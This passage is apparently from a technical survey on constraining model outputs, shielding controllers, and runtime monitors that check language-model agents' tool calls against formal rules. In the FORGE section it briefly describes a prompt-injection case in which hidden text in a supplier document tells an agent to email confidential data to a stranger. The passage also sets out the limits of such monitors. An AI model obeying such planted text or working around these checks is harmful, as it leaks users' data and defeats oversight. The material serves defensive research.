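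Programming languages need a grammar, which describes how expressions can nest inside one another. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a small language for operations on strings of bits. Once the model has written "(bv", the only possible operators are bvand, bvlshr and bvor, so the next token has to continue one of them.

A grammar can guarantee that brackets match, but not that a program uses each value correctly. Type-constrained generation also checks whether a value is text, a number or something else. In TypeScript, if a program needs a number and the model writes `name`, which holds text, the mask can't reject it yet, because the model may be about to write `name.length`, which is a number. So the checker has to search for a continuation of the right type, which takes more work than parsing.

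*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) studies what happens when the programs a constraint allows differ from those the task needs. A constraint that is too narrow rules out some correct programs, and one that is too broad lets errors through. When the constraint matched the task, masking helped the small Gemma-2-2B more than the larger Qwen-2.5-32B.

Masking itself adds little delay. Özgü and colleagues tested it with Mistral-7B, an older and fairly small model. Outputs on the bit-string tasks took an average of 2.97 seconds with a mask and 3.40 seconds without one. Database queries averaged 3.86 seconds with a mask and 5.16 seconds without one. The masked runs were probably faster because their outputs were shorter.

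The guarantee has practical limits. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) notes that applying the mask requires access to the model's probabilities, so customers of a hosted model may depend on the provider to do it. Masking also ensures only that the text so far can still be completed into a valid output. If the model reaches its length limit halfway through a JSON answer, the answer is left incomplete and other software can't read it.

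### How masking distorts the odds

Suppose a model must choose between two tokens, and gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1. If it continues without a mask, the finished string is valid 1% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B.

| First token | Model's probability | Chance of a valid string | Both together | Share of valid strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 9% |
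| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.090 | 91% |

Both tokens can lead to a valid string, so the mask permits both and the model chooses A 90% of the time. It must then complete one of the few valid strings that start with A, even though only 9% of the valid strings it would write without the mask start that way. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) attributes this mismatch to committing to a beginning even when its most likely continuations are errors.

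The usual aim is to preserve the model's relative probabilities for valid strings. *AdapTrack* (2025) states this as P(s | c) / P(s′ | c) = P(s) / P(s′), where s and s′ are any two valid strings and c is the constraint. The semantic probabilistic layer achieves this by computing the normalising constant Z. For a language model, Z would be a sum over every valid string the model could generate, and *GrammarRL* (2026) notes that computing it exactly is generally impractical.

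A simple way to avoid this is rejection sampling, in which the model writes without a mask and the software discards invalid results. This gives exactly the right odds. In the example, 9.9% of unmasked strings are valid, so getting a valid one takes about ten attempts on average. If one string in a million were valid, it would take about a million attempts.

ASAp records which beginnings led to dead ends and makes them less likely in later samples, so its odds approach the right ones as samples accumulate. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) instead uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which revises an output repeatedly. The paper also notes that Ctrl-G, which steers the language model with a simpler statistical model, can't easily handle full grammars and doesn't guarantee convergence to the right odds.

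Özgü and colleagues propose SHIM, which estimates each token's chance of leading to a valid string and multiplies the token's probability by that estimate. With perfect estimates, SHIM would multiply A's 0.9 by 0.01 and B's 0.1 by 0.9, which gives the correct odds of about 1 to 10. To train SHIM, they draw 1,000 unmasked outputs for each grammar and note which are valid. A small model then learns to predict validity from the candidate token and the parser's current state.

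The comparison of the methods covered 14 grammars. KL divergence measures how far a method's probabilities are from the correct ones, and it is zero when they match.

| Method | Average KL divergence | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Masking alone | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |
| SHIM, small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |

ASAp did worse than masking partly because the researchers stopped it at 100 samples per grammar. It was already the slowest method, taking about 84 minutes to produce a single output on a full database grammar. SHIM was less consistent on database queries. Its logistic regression came closer than masking to the right odds on three of the four queries tested, but was further away on the fourth. SHIM may also work poorly where the distortion is worst, because if a model almost never writes valid output, 1,000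 samples contain few valid examples to learn from.

GrammarRL instead trains the language model itself, using reinforcement learning with the mask switched on and rewarding good complete outputs. The model can then learn to avoid beginnings that lead to poor outputs under the mask, but the method requires this extra training.

Özgü and colleagues measured how closely each method preserved the model's own probabilities. They did not measure how often the database queries returned the right data, and a method can preserve those probabilities and still produce wrong answers.

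### Whether a required format harms reasoning

Critics argue that format constraints make models reason worse. Models often do better on problems with several steps when they write out their working first, which they can't do if a schema puts the answer before the explanation. The mask can also force the model to split text into tokens in unfamiliar ways. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that accuracy can drop significantly when the pieces a grammar expects don't line up with the model's tokens. For instance, a model that normally writes a quotation mark and a colon as one token may have to write them separately.

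Defenders reply that these are faults in particular schemas and tools. A developer can put a free-text field for reasoning before the answer, or start masking only once the model has finished reasoning. DOMINO, the method in *Guiding LLMs The Right Way*, lets tokens span several pieces of the grammar, and it often produces text faster than a model with no constraint. Masking also makes some answers readable to other software that otherwise would not be, which may be why the smaller model gained more on code.

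The defenders are right that a mask that blocks only dead ends can't lower average accuracy, provided the prompt stays the same and invalid answers count as wrong. When the software scales up the permitted tokens, it divides their probabilities by a number no greater than 1, so every valid string becomes at least as likely as it was without the mask. The distortion in the earlier example makes masking worse than rejection sampling, but not worse than using the model's first attempt.

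If accuracy falls, there must be another cause. The prompt or schema may discourage reasoning, the mask may block tokens it should allow, or the comparison may count free-form answers as correct even when they don't fit the format. A fair test would keep the prompt and the space allowed for reasoning the same, and change only whether the mask is on. If a model already writes valid output 99% of the time, the mask can change at most 1% of its answers, so most of any remaining loss of accuracy would come from the format itself. Developers can reduce that loss by designing a better schema.

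### Valid but wrong

These methods guarantee the form of an output and any relations that the rule describes. For example, Stoian and colleagues require a patient's highest haemoglobin reading in medical data to be at least as high as the lowest. A network that extracts readings from a patient's notes could report 14 and 12 when the notes give 11 and 9, and still satisfy this requirement. Similarly, a schema can limit refunds to the gift cards on a customer's account if the developer builds the list of allowed cards from the account for each request, but it can't establish that the customer is owed a refund.

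Correction can also hide useful evidence. A traffic light with no colour in the network's output is a sign of uncertainty, and a car could respond by slowing down. If a layer changes that output to a green light, the rest of the car's software no longer receives that sign. Developers should therefore keep the raw output and record how often, and by how much, the layer changes it.

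## Overriding unsafe actions in control systems

A schema or a correction layer checks each output separately. That isn't enough for a machine that moves, because an action can be harmless when taken and still leave no safe action afterwards. A car that holds its speed for another tenth of a second may hit nothing in that time but no longer be able to stop before it reaches a wall. Engineers have three related ways to prevent this. A shield removes such actions from the controller's options, the Simplex architecture switches to a simpler controller while a safe action still exists, and a control barrier function changes the action only as much as safety requires. All three need a model of how the machine responds to its controls.

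### Keeping enough room to stop

Suppose a vehicle drives at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. It can brake at 5 m/s², and a neural network chooses its action every 0.1 seconds. At speed v and braking rate b, a vehicle needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, which is 10 metres here. To judge an action, we add the distance the vehicle covers in the next 0.1 seconds to the distance it would then need to stop.

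| Action for 0.1 s | Distance covered | Speed afterwards | Distance to stop from there | Total needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 0.98 m | 9.5 m/s | 9.03 m | 10.0 m |
| Coast | 1.00 m | 10.0 m/s | 10.00 m | 11.0 m |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 1.01 m | 10.2 m/s | 10.40 m | 11.4 m |

If the gap to the obstacle is 11.2 metres, a shield lets the network brake or coast but not accelerate. If the network coasts, the gap shrinks to 10.2 metres and the shield allows only braking. A simpler check that tested only for a collision within the next 0.1 seconds would keep allowing acceleration until the obstacle was about a metre away.

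The vehicle also has to start far enough from the obstacle to avoid it. At 10 m/s and 9 metres away, it will crash whatever the network does. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) uses the term "winning states" for states from which some strategy keeps the system safe. A shield can ensure safety only from these states.

### How a program computes a shield

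A formula is enough for one vehicle and one obstacle. For more complicated rules, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) showed in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* how a program can compute the shield from two descriptions. The first is a safety automaton, a simple machine that reads the trace one step at a time and enters an error state when the trace breaks the rule. The second is an abstraction of the environment, which lists what might happen after each action. The abstraction can be coarse, but it must include everything the real environment can do.

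The program combines the two into a game. In each round the environment picks the next observation and the system picks an action, and the system loses if the game reaches the error state. The program computes the winning region, which contains every state from which the system can avoid the error state forever. It can start with all the safe states, remove any from which the environment can force the system out of the set, and repeat until no such states remain. The shield permits an action only if the next state is certain to be in the winning region.

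The main example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The combined game has 602 states. The shield blocks the controller from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres per second could add 6 litres while nothing flows out. The program derived the 93-litre limit by looking ahead, without being given it in the rules.

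Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if the action could lead to an unavoidable violation in some environment consistent with the abstraction. A coarse abstraction is consistent with many environments that don't exist, so it makes a shield overcautious.

The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it. If it replaces actions during training, developers have to decide whether to penalise the agent for its original choice. Without a penalty, the agent has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions, and even with one it may not stop, so the shield has to stay on after training either way.

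The original experiments were small simulations, including robots on grids, a car driving around a block, the water tank and the Atari game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. Each shield for the grids, the car and the tank took about two seconds or less to compute. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In *Seaquest* the shield prevented violations without changing the score, and in most of the other tasks the shielded agents learned faster. On one grid, however, the agent found the best route only when it ranked three actions and received no penalty for unsafe ones.

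Larger problems are harder because they have more states. The computation grows in proportion to the number of states, according to *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023). Each new quantity multiplies that number. If we record gaps of up to 100 metres in steps of 0.1 metres and speeds of up to 30 m/s in steps of 0.1 m/s, our vehicle has 300,000 states. A second obstacle with its own gap and speed raises that to 90 billion. Alshiekh and colleagues reduce the problem by leaving out anything that doesn't affect safety, such as the tank's energy use. This works well only when the rule concerns a few quantities, which isn't the case on a crowded street.

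### Handing control to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture avoids computing the whole winning region. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its main parts:

- The primary controller does the ordinary work. It may be a neural network, complicated software or a human pilot.
- The safety controller is simple enough for engineers to verify.
- The monitor detects when a violation is approaching and switches to the safety controller.

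In the braking example, the safety controller applies the brakes fully. The monitor only has to check whether full braking would still work after the network's next action. If that action is to accelerate with an 11.2-metre gap, the monitor switches to braking, even though coasting would also have been safe and a shield would have allowed it.

How early the monitor has to switch depends on the quality of the safety controller. Suppose engineers can verify a braking controller only up to 3 m/s². At that deceleration the vehicle needs 16.7 metres to stop, so the monitor has to take over once the gap falls below 17.7 metres, instead of 11.0. The vehicle loses 6.7 metres of usable road, even with the same brakes, because the engineers could prove less about how the controller uses them.

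*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the backup controller in advance. The system checks the backup's plans as it runs, so the backup can itself be a neural network. In the braking example, the backup would propose a complete plan for stopping after the network's next action, and a program would check that plan against the model. If the plan passed, the vehicle would take the action and store the plan; otherwise it would carry out the last plan that passed. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the architecture is safe, and in a case study with simulated F-16s it prevented collisions even though the neural controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands. The proof relies on the check instead of the backup controller, so the check has to finish within each time step and needs an accurate model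 of the aircraft.

In the traditional Simplex design, once the safety controller takes over, it stays in control permanently. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, let the network resume control when that is safe, and retrain it while the safety controller is in charge so that it needs fewer interventions. They tested this on a rover crossing an obstacle field and on a controller for an artificial pancreas. The design partly addresses DARPA's complaint that a vehicle whose backup keeps taking over never finishes its mission.

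Some machines have no obvious safe fallback. A car can usually stop, but a drone inspecting a mine can't simply switch off its motors. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a project in which a drone that loses its signal underground has to retrace its path and land, without GPS and without hitting walls, equipment or people. That fallback depends on navigation and obstacle detection, so it is much harder to verify than a brake.

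### Correcting an action as little as possible

Many controllers choose from a continuous range of actions, such as any acceleration between −5 and 2 m/s². A control barrier function calculates how far the action has to move to stay safe. Engineers choose a function h of the machine's state x that is zero or positive where the machine is safe and negative elsewhere. They then require

dh/dt ≥ −αh

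where α is a positive constant. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. A machine that starts with h at or above zero therefore stays there.

In the braking example, we can let h be the gap d minus the stopping distance, so h = d − v²/10. The gap shrinks at rate v, and the speed changes at the chosen acceleration u. The inequality then becomes

u ≤ 5(αh/v − 1)

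With a gap of 11.2 metres and a speed of 10 m/s, h is 1.2 metres. If α is 10 per second, u can be at most 1 m/s². If the network outputs 2 m/s², the vehicle accelerates at 1 m/s², the closest permitted value. If α is 1 per second, the limit is −4.4 m/s² and the vehicle has to brake almost fully. A smaller α makes the approach to the obstacle gentler but triggers intervention much earlier.

When there are several controls, such as steering and braking, the filter solves

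minimise ‖u − u_network‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x)

where the machine's motion follows dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u. The constraint is linear in u, so a computer can usually solve the problem within one control step. It is the same operation as the projection layer that adjusted the two power stations, except that the limit now comes from a prediction about motion.

Finding a suitable h is the hard part. The gap alone doesn't work, because its rate of change is −v whatever the acceleration is, so the inequality would put no limit on the action. Subtracting the stopping distance from the gap makes the inequality limit the acceleration and ensures that full braking always satisfies it while h is at least zero. For a walking robot, there may be no formula for h that does both.

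The guarantee also assumes that the filter updates continuously, so it can fail slightly in software, which updates in discrete steps. If our vehicle holds the permitted 1 m/s² for 0.1 seconds, it needs 11.206 metres to stop, 6 millimetres more than it has. Engineers can add a margin or use a version of the inequality for discrete steps.

### When the sensor or the model is wrong

Suppose the true gap is 10.7 metres and the sensor overstates it by 0.5 metres. The shield receives a reading of 11.2 metres and permits coasting. The true gap falls to 9.7 metres, but the vehicle needs 10 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 1.7 m/s. Braking at once would have stopped it with 0.7 metres to spare. The shield followed its rule, and a Simplex monitor or barrier function using the same sensor would fail in the same way.

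If engineers know that a distance sensor's error never exceeds 0.5 metres, they can subtract that amount from every reading. The vehicle then brakes in time, but it brakes half a metre early whenever the sensor is accurate. Delay also causes error, since a reading that is 0.1 seconds old overstates the gap by a metre when the gap is closing at 10 metres per second.

If a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², the vehicle needs 12.5 metres to stop, so a gap of 11.2 metres is already too small. Correcting the sensor doesn't help because the error is in the model. The engineers could assume 4 m/s² all year round, but this would require longer gaps on dry days. They could instead detect the wet surface and switch to a different model, but safety would then depend on the detector.

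In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose an architecture for machines that use large pretrained models, with a Simplex layer at its base. They warn that sensor noise and perception errors carry over into the symbolic description of the scene. They therefore want perception components to report their uncertainty and the conditions under which their output is reliable, and to report "unknown" when those conditions fail. For example, if a sensor reports a gap of between 10.7 and 11.7 metres, the shield can use that range to choose braking. The proposal is a research agenda and has not been tested as a system. It also depends on the reported range containing the true gap.

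Partial observation makes shields more overcautious. If a parked van hides a crossing, a cautious shield has to slow the car enough for anything that might be behind the van, including a child about to step out. The shield could permit more if it used the probability of each possibility, but someone has to supply those probabilities. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that existing shields for partially observed environments also require the safety-relevant dynamics to be known. For their physical robot, which had no overhead view of the room, Corsi and colleagues used safety rules that depended only on the current laser readings. The shield therefore didn't have to account for what was out of sight. This simpler approach suits a slow indoor robot better than a car.

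### Shields that accept some risk

A shield that guards against every possible event may block every action. If a vehicle's brakes have a one-in-a-million chance of failing, no state near an obstacle is completely safe. Probabilistic shields instead allow an action if the chance of a safety violation stays below a set limit.

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested such shields when the designers know which events can follow each action but not their probabilities. Their method estimates these probabilities while the agent learns and updates the shield every 1,000 training episodes. The shield permits an action if the chance of a violation within the next h steps is at most 5%, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. If no action meets this limit, the shield permits those whose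 risk is within one percentage point of the lowest available.

The estimates are ranges. Suppose the chance that an action leads to a violation is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the 30% figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the 10% figure and allows it.

The researchers ran each configuration 100 times in five simulated environments. The table shows how look-ahead length affected the robust shield in two of them. In "crossroads", the agent starts by choosing between a safe road and a dangerous one with higher rewards, then has to follow the chosen road for 100 steps. In "gravity", the agent has to collect rewards near a gravity well without falling in.

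| Steps of look-ahead | Crossroads, reward | Crossroads, unsafe episodes | Gravity, reward | Gravity, unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 50 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

In the crossroads environment, a shield that looked 75 steps ahead still let the agent take the dangerous road, and by the time the danger was within 75 steps, the agent could no longer turn back. In the gravity environment, each extension of the lookahead made the agent safer but reduced its reward. A designer who doesn't know how far ahead the danger lies may choose the wrong lookahead. Marra and colleagues point out that looking further ahead can also greatly increase the computation.

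The 5% limit also doesn't guarantee that at most 5% of episodes are unsafe. In a third environment, where an aircraft has to avoid another that changes altitude at random, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes with the standard settings. The program had too little data about the other aircraft, so most of the time no action met the limit and the shield used its fallback rule. Even when actions do meet the limit, the shield doesn't account for the risk the agent has already taken, so acceptable risks can add up over several actions.

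When the model is learned during training, a robust shield can prevent it from improving. The shield treats an unfamiliar action as dangerous, and if the agent never tries that action, the estimate of its risk stays the same. In the aircraft task, the agent found an imperfect route early, and the shield kept it there because everything else looked worse. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent choose from all actions, including blocked ones, when it explores at random, which it does on 5% of training steps. This helps the agent learn but removes enforcement on those steps, which I would accept in a simulator but not on a road.

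Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid both problems by collecting data beforehand and tracking risk over the whole run. The agent starts with a violation budget of, say, 5%. If an action is equally likely to lead to a clear road or a crowded one, the shield may assign a budget of 1% to the clear road and 9% to the crowded one, because the average is still 5%. Each budget must be at least as large as the lowest risk achievable from that point. For a model with a finite number of states, the researchers prove that the shield allows exactly the policies that keep the total risk within the limit.

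Their program also learns ranges for the probabilities and assumes the worst values within them. The guarantee therefore holds with a chosen confidence, the probability that the ranges contain the true values. In their experiments, rewards improved as they collected more samples, while a shield based on single estimates sometimes exceeded the permitted risk. The data must still come from the environment where the agent will work. For example, braking data from dry roads would produce narrow ranges and high confidence, but both would be wrong in the rain.

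*ProSh* (2025) uses a learned critic, a function trained to estimate the risk under a backup policy. This removes the need for an explicit model, but the guarantee then depends on the critic's accuracy. The theoretical results also focus on environments without randomness. *ProSh* suggests a safety margin that adapts to the critic's accuracy, particularly early in training. Unless someone can bound the critic's error, the design has the same weakness as any other learned guard.

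### Evidence from aircraft

The best-known system of this kind in aviation is Auto GCAS, the US Air Force's automatic ground-collision avoidance system. When an aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes control, rolls the aircraft and pulls up. The manoeuvre is fixed in advance, which makes it much easier to analyse than a general autopilot. Intervening early would interfere with ordinary flying, because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose.

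Auto GCAS overrides human pilots, so its record is evidence about the Simplex structure, not about neural networks. It shows that the structure doesn't require a verified primary controller, since nobody can verify a pilot. But a network may approach the ground more often than a pilot would, or in attitudes that the designers didn't consider.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) sets out safety conditions for a planned test in which a neural network would fly as wingman to a lead aircraft. Runtime assurance would prevent collisions and keep the network's aircraft inside a set area. The analysis considers two test aircraft that can imitate others, the X-62 VISTA and a Calspan Learjet. A human safety pilot would be ready to take over at any time, and the team would simulate every scenario before flying it in daylight.

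The plan includes tests of the collision and boundary protection with a scripted controller as well as the network. The script is useful because a good network might rarely come close enough to danger to trigger the protection, whereas a script can do so on demand. The team would choose every scenario in advance, and a person could step in if the automatic protection failed. These conditions make the test safer but limit how far a success would generalise. The document is a hazard analysis and contains no flight results.

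### A rules engine for engineering software

The same structure can control software that runs simulations or machinery. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company MSBAI in which learned models propose actions and a symbolic rules engine checks each consequential one before it reaches a tool or a machine. The rules cover units, permitted ranges and conditions that must hold before an action. If a proposal breaks a rule, the engine can block it, switch to a fallback or refer it to a person. In a planned application to small nuclear reactors, the engine would reject any control command predicted to leave the fuel too hot, so that check would be only as reliable as the prediction.

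Grosvenor and colleagues support their design with an ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time. The task was to generate the grids engineers use to simulate airflow, for 312 aircraft surfaces with three repetitions. They measured how well the grids captured the boundary layer, the thin layer of air next to the surface.

| Component removed | Boundary-layer capture |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
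| Symbolic constraints | 85% |
| Planning by reinforcement learning | 80% |
| Learned representations | 75% |

The developers conclude that the symbolic layer has a measurable effect, and the 13-point drop supports that. But the experiment measured grid quality, not how many dangerous actions the rules engine stopped, and a poor grid wastes computing time without hurting anyone. Removing either learned component reduced grid quality more than removing the rules did. The figures also come from the developers' own 2025 paper and an older grid generator. They are reasonable evidence that explicit constraints can improve an engineering workflow, but very little evidence about whether the same engine would keep a reactor safe.

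## Checking the tool calls of language-model agents

A language-model agent for an airline acts only by sending tool calls to booking software. A monitor can therefore read each action exactly before it takes effect, without predicting how a machine will respond. But whether a call is allowed often depends on what happened earlier in the conversation, and an agent whose call is refused may not find another way to complete the task.

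### The flown-flight rule as a formula

He and colleagues write the rule in first-order logic, which can make claims about every item or some item in a collection. With simpler names for the tools, the formula is:

∀c ∈ Cancel. ∃k ∈ NotFlown. k ≺ c ∧ k.reservation = c.reservation ∧ k.result = true

Cancel is the set of cancellation calls in the trace. NotFlown is the set of calls to a checking tool that returns "true" if the passenger has flown no part of the trip. The symbol ≺ means "came before". Every cancellation must therefore come after a check that returned "true" for the same reservation.

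The rule needs all three conditions. If it didn't specify the order, the agent could cancel before checking. If it didn't require the reservations to match, the agent could check one trip and cancel another. If it didn't depend on the result, the agent could learn from the check that the flight had left and cancel anyway.

In their tests, He and colleagues used a longer version, because the real checking tool takes a list of flights instead of a reservation number. This version also requires that the agent has looked up the reservation and that the flights it checks are the ones the lookup returned.

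The longer version still accepts an out-of-date check, even when a later one contradicts it. If a check at nine o'clock returns "true" and a second check at half past ten returns "false", a cancellation at eleven still satisfies the formula. We can close this gap by adding that no check between k and c returned "false":

¬∃m ∈ NotFlown. k ≺ m ≺ c ∧ m.reservation = c.reservation ∧ m.result = false

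This only helps if the agent makes the second check.

### Stepping through a monitor

Before each tool call, the monitor makes a temporary copy of the trace, adds the proposed call without a result, and evaluates the rules on the copy.

| Proposed call | What the monitor finds | Decision | Recorded trace afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up RES123 | No rule restricts lookups | Allow | Lookup |
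| Cancel RES123 | A cancellation with no earlier check | Block | Lookup |
| Check RES123 for flown flights | No rule restricts this check | Allow; it returns "true" | Lookup, check |
| Cancel RES123 | An earlier check on RES123 returned "true" | Allow | Lookup, check, cancellation |

The blocked cancellation never reaches the booking system, and the agent receives a message with the broken rule and an instruction to run the check first. When the monitor allows a call, the software runs it and the monitor records the call and its result.

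The monitor only has to loop through the recorded calls to evaluate the formula. It also lists in advance which rules concern which tools, so a lookup call doesn't trigger a check of the cancellation rules. He and colleagues found that the monitor's checks take very little time compared with running the language model. With GPT-5.4-mini, a typical step took about 1 second with the monitor and 2.5 seconds without it. They attribute the difference to the monitor blocking calls that would otherwise have led the agent into long recoveries.

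The monitor has to allow or block a proposed call before the call runs, so it cannot use the result. It can enforce a limit on refunds if the agent states the amount in the call, but not if the refund tool calculates the amount and pays it in one step. Developers can avoid this problem by splitting the tool into one that calculates the amount and another that pays it.

### Calls, order and the origin of data

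Some rules can be checked without a trace. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, give the example of a cancellation tool that first verifies that the ticket belongs to the user named in the call. This is a per-call precondition, which depends only on the proposed call and the current database.

The flown-flight rule can also be written as a precondition, if the booking software looks up the flight's status itself and refuses to cancel a trip already under way. For this rule, a precondition is better than the trace formula because it tests whether the passenger has flown rather than whether the agent asked. But a precondition can't enforce a rule about the conversation's history, such as requiring the customer to agree to a price before the agent charges a card.

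Rules about history need a record of earlier events. AgentSpec, which Wang, Poskitt and Sun introduced in 2025, lets developers write rules that name a triggering action, the conditions to test and the response if a test fails. In Agent-C, Kamath and colleagues provide a small language with predicates for order. This rule requires the agent to open a file before reading it:

Before(read(file = f₁), True, open(file = f₂), f₁ = f₂)

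A similar predicate, After, can require the agent to close every file it opens. Agent-C enforces both kinds of rule by using a solver to check whether the trace, with the proposed call added, could still continue in a way that satisfies every rule. If the agent tries to read a file it hasn't opened, no later call can fix the violation, so Agent-C rejects the call. Opening a file is always acceptable, because the agent could still close it. If the agent then tries to finish with the file open, Agent-C ends the run with an error, but can't close the file for the agent.

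Agent-C can also query the database. Under one retail policy, the agent must identify the customer before it looks up an order, and the order must belong to that customer. The trace contains the customer's identity but may not contain the order's owner, because the lookup that would return the owner is the call being checked. Agent-C therefore runs a separate, read-only query that the tool's developers supplied. This works only if nothing else changes the database between the query and the call. Kamath and colleagues say that AgentSpec's rules cannot refer to information in the database.

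Order is still too coarse for some rules. Suppose an agent reads a document from an outside supplier, and the document contains hidden text telling the agent to email internal data to a stranger. The email tool is harmless in itself, and so is reading the document. The danger comes from an email that draws on both the untrusted document and a confidential file. FORGE, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, handles this with rules about provenance, meaning where the content of an action came from:

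- An event is tainted if it is untrusted input, or if it depends on a tainted event.
- An event carries a secret if it is sensitive input, or if it depends on an event that carries a secret.
- The monitor denies any message to an outside recipient that is tainted and carries a secret.

The first two rules are recursive, so they track influence through any number of steps. If one agent reads the document and passes a summary to a second agent, the second agent's email is tainted too. FORGE records events as a graph rather than a single sequence because several agents may be working at once and only some of their actions affect one another.

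But the monitor can't determine which of the texts a language model has read influenced a particular sentence, so in FORGE's basic model an event may depend on anything the same agent did or read earlier. Under the rules above, an agent that has read both the supplier's document and the confidential file can no longer email anyone outside, even to confirm the time of a meeting. For a single agent, the provenance rule therefore blocks almost as much as an order rule would. The distinction is more useful when several agents handle different material. FORGE's developers report that on AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks of this kind, it was about as secure as an earlier information-flow method and let agents complete substantially more tasks. They also say that the guarantee holds only if every action passes through the monitor before it takes effect and the facts given to the monitor are accurate.

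| Kind of rule | What the check uses | Airline example | Example it cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-call precondition | The proposed call and the current database | The reservation belongs to the customer | The customer agreed to the price first |
| Order rule | Earlier calls and their results | The customer agreed to the price first | No outside document influenced this email |
| Provenance rule | The chain of possible influences | No outside document influenced an email containing passport details | The email is polite |

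### How many requirements software can check

Hong and colleagues wanted to know how often such checks could be used in practice. They first searched for benchmarks released between January 2022 and March 2026 that test the security or safety of agents with tools. Of the 80 they found, 49 state no safety requirements, and another 19 give only a goal without defining its key term, such as refusing anything "unsafe". These 68 benchmarks make up 85% of the total. Seven others state requirements precise enough to verify, and they could not classify the remaining five.

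When a benchmark states no rule, its designers' expectations appear only in the scoring. AgentHarm, for example, counts refusing to forge a passport as correct but includes no instruction to put safety ahead of the user's request. CRMArena-Pro, which tests agents that handle sales records, has one question about whether a sales lead is qualified that the agent is supposed to refuse on privacy grounds. In another task, the agent is supposed to answer almost the same question, so no single rule would get both tasks right.

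The 85% figure describes what researchers test rather than what companies write down, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. An airline has a cancellation policy even if no benchmark includes it. Some benchmark designers may also have left rules out deliberately, to test the model's own judgement. Still, the figure means that a good score on most of these benchmarks is weak evidence that an agent will follow a particular written rule. The five benchmarks whose verifiable rules apply to every task all concern agents with a fixed job and a limited set of tools, where it is easier to list in advance what could go wrong.

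For their second study, the researchers took three policies apart and judged whether software could enforce each requirement.

| Benchmark | Agent's job | Requirements | Enforceable by software | Share of these that a per-call check covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | Airline customer service | 51 | 42 (82%) | 81% |
| CAR-bench | In-car voice assistant | 18 | 17 (94%) | 65% |
| MedAgentBench | Managing medical records | 57 | 34 (60%) | 47% |
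| All three | | 126 | 93 (74%) | |

Three other simple mechanisms cover most of what per-call checks miss. A schema can restrict the form of the agent's output. Ordinary software can ask the user to confirm an action, instead of leaving the agent to ask. A fixed template can replace a message the agent would otherwise write. Together with per-call checks, these mechanisms cover 88 of the 93 enforceable requirements, or 95%. The other five, all from the medical policy, need rules about order or information flow.

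This seems to conflict with the work of He and colleagues, who wrote 24 formulas over the trace for the same airline policy, but the two groups put the check in different places. A program with access to the database can look up a fact directly, so it needs no record of whether the agent looked it up. A developer who can change the booking software should therefore usually start by adding checks there. Trace formulas are more useful when a rule depends on what happened earlier, or when another company owns the tools and the developer can only watch the calls.

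The 74% figure includes rules from a medical safety policy that the researchers generated with language models, because MedAgentBench had no policy of its own. In the two policies that people wrote, the share is 59 out of 69, or 86%. A more important limitation is that the researchers chose τ²-Bench and CAR-bench because their rules were already fairly precise, and asked for verifiable rules when they generated the medical policy. The result therefore doesn't show what share of all the norms that matter to a business or hospital could be enforced by software.

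The requirements that these checks can't enforce fall into four groups: tone and manner, bans on made-up information, set procedures for a conversation, and rules that need common sense. Under the airline policy, for example, the agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, but software can't reliably recognise every way of asking. Software could instead block compensation until the customer types the exact word "compensation", but that would deny compensation to a customer who wrote, "What will you give me for the delay?"

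### The same rules in the prompt and in software

In their third study, Hong and colleagues ran agents with the full policy in the prompt, then ran them again with software checks added. They used GPT-4o and GPT-5, which are now old. In the runs without checks, they counted the tasks in which a check would have blocked at least one tool call.

| Tasks | Model | Tasks with a violation, prompt only | Task success, prompt only | Task success, with checks |
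|---|---|---|---|---|
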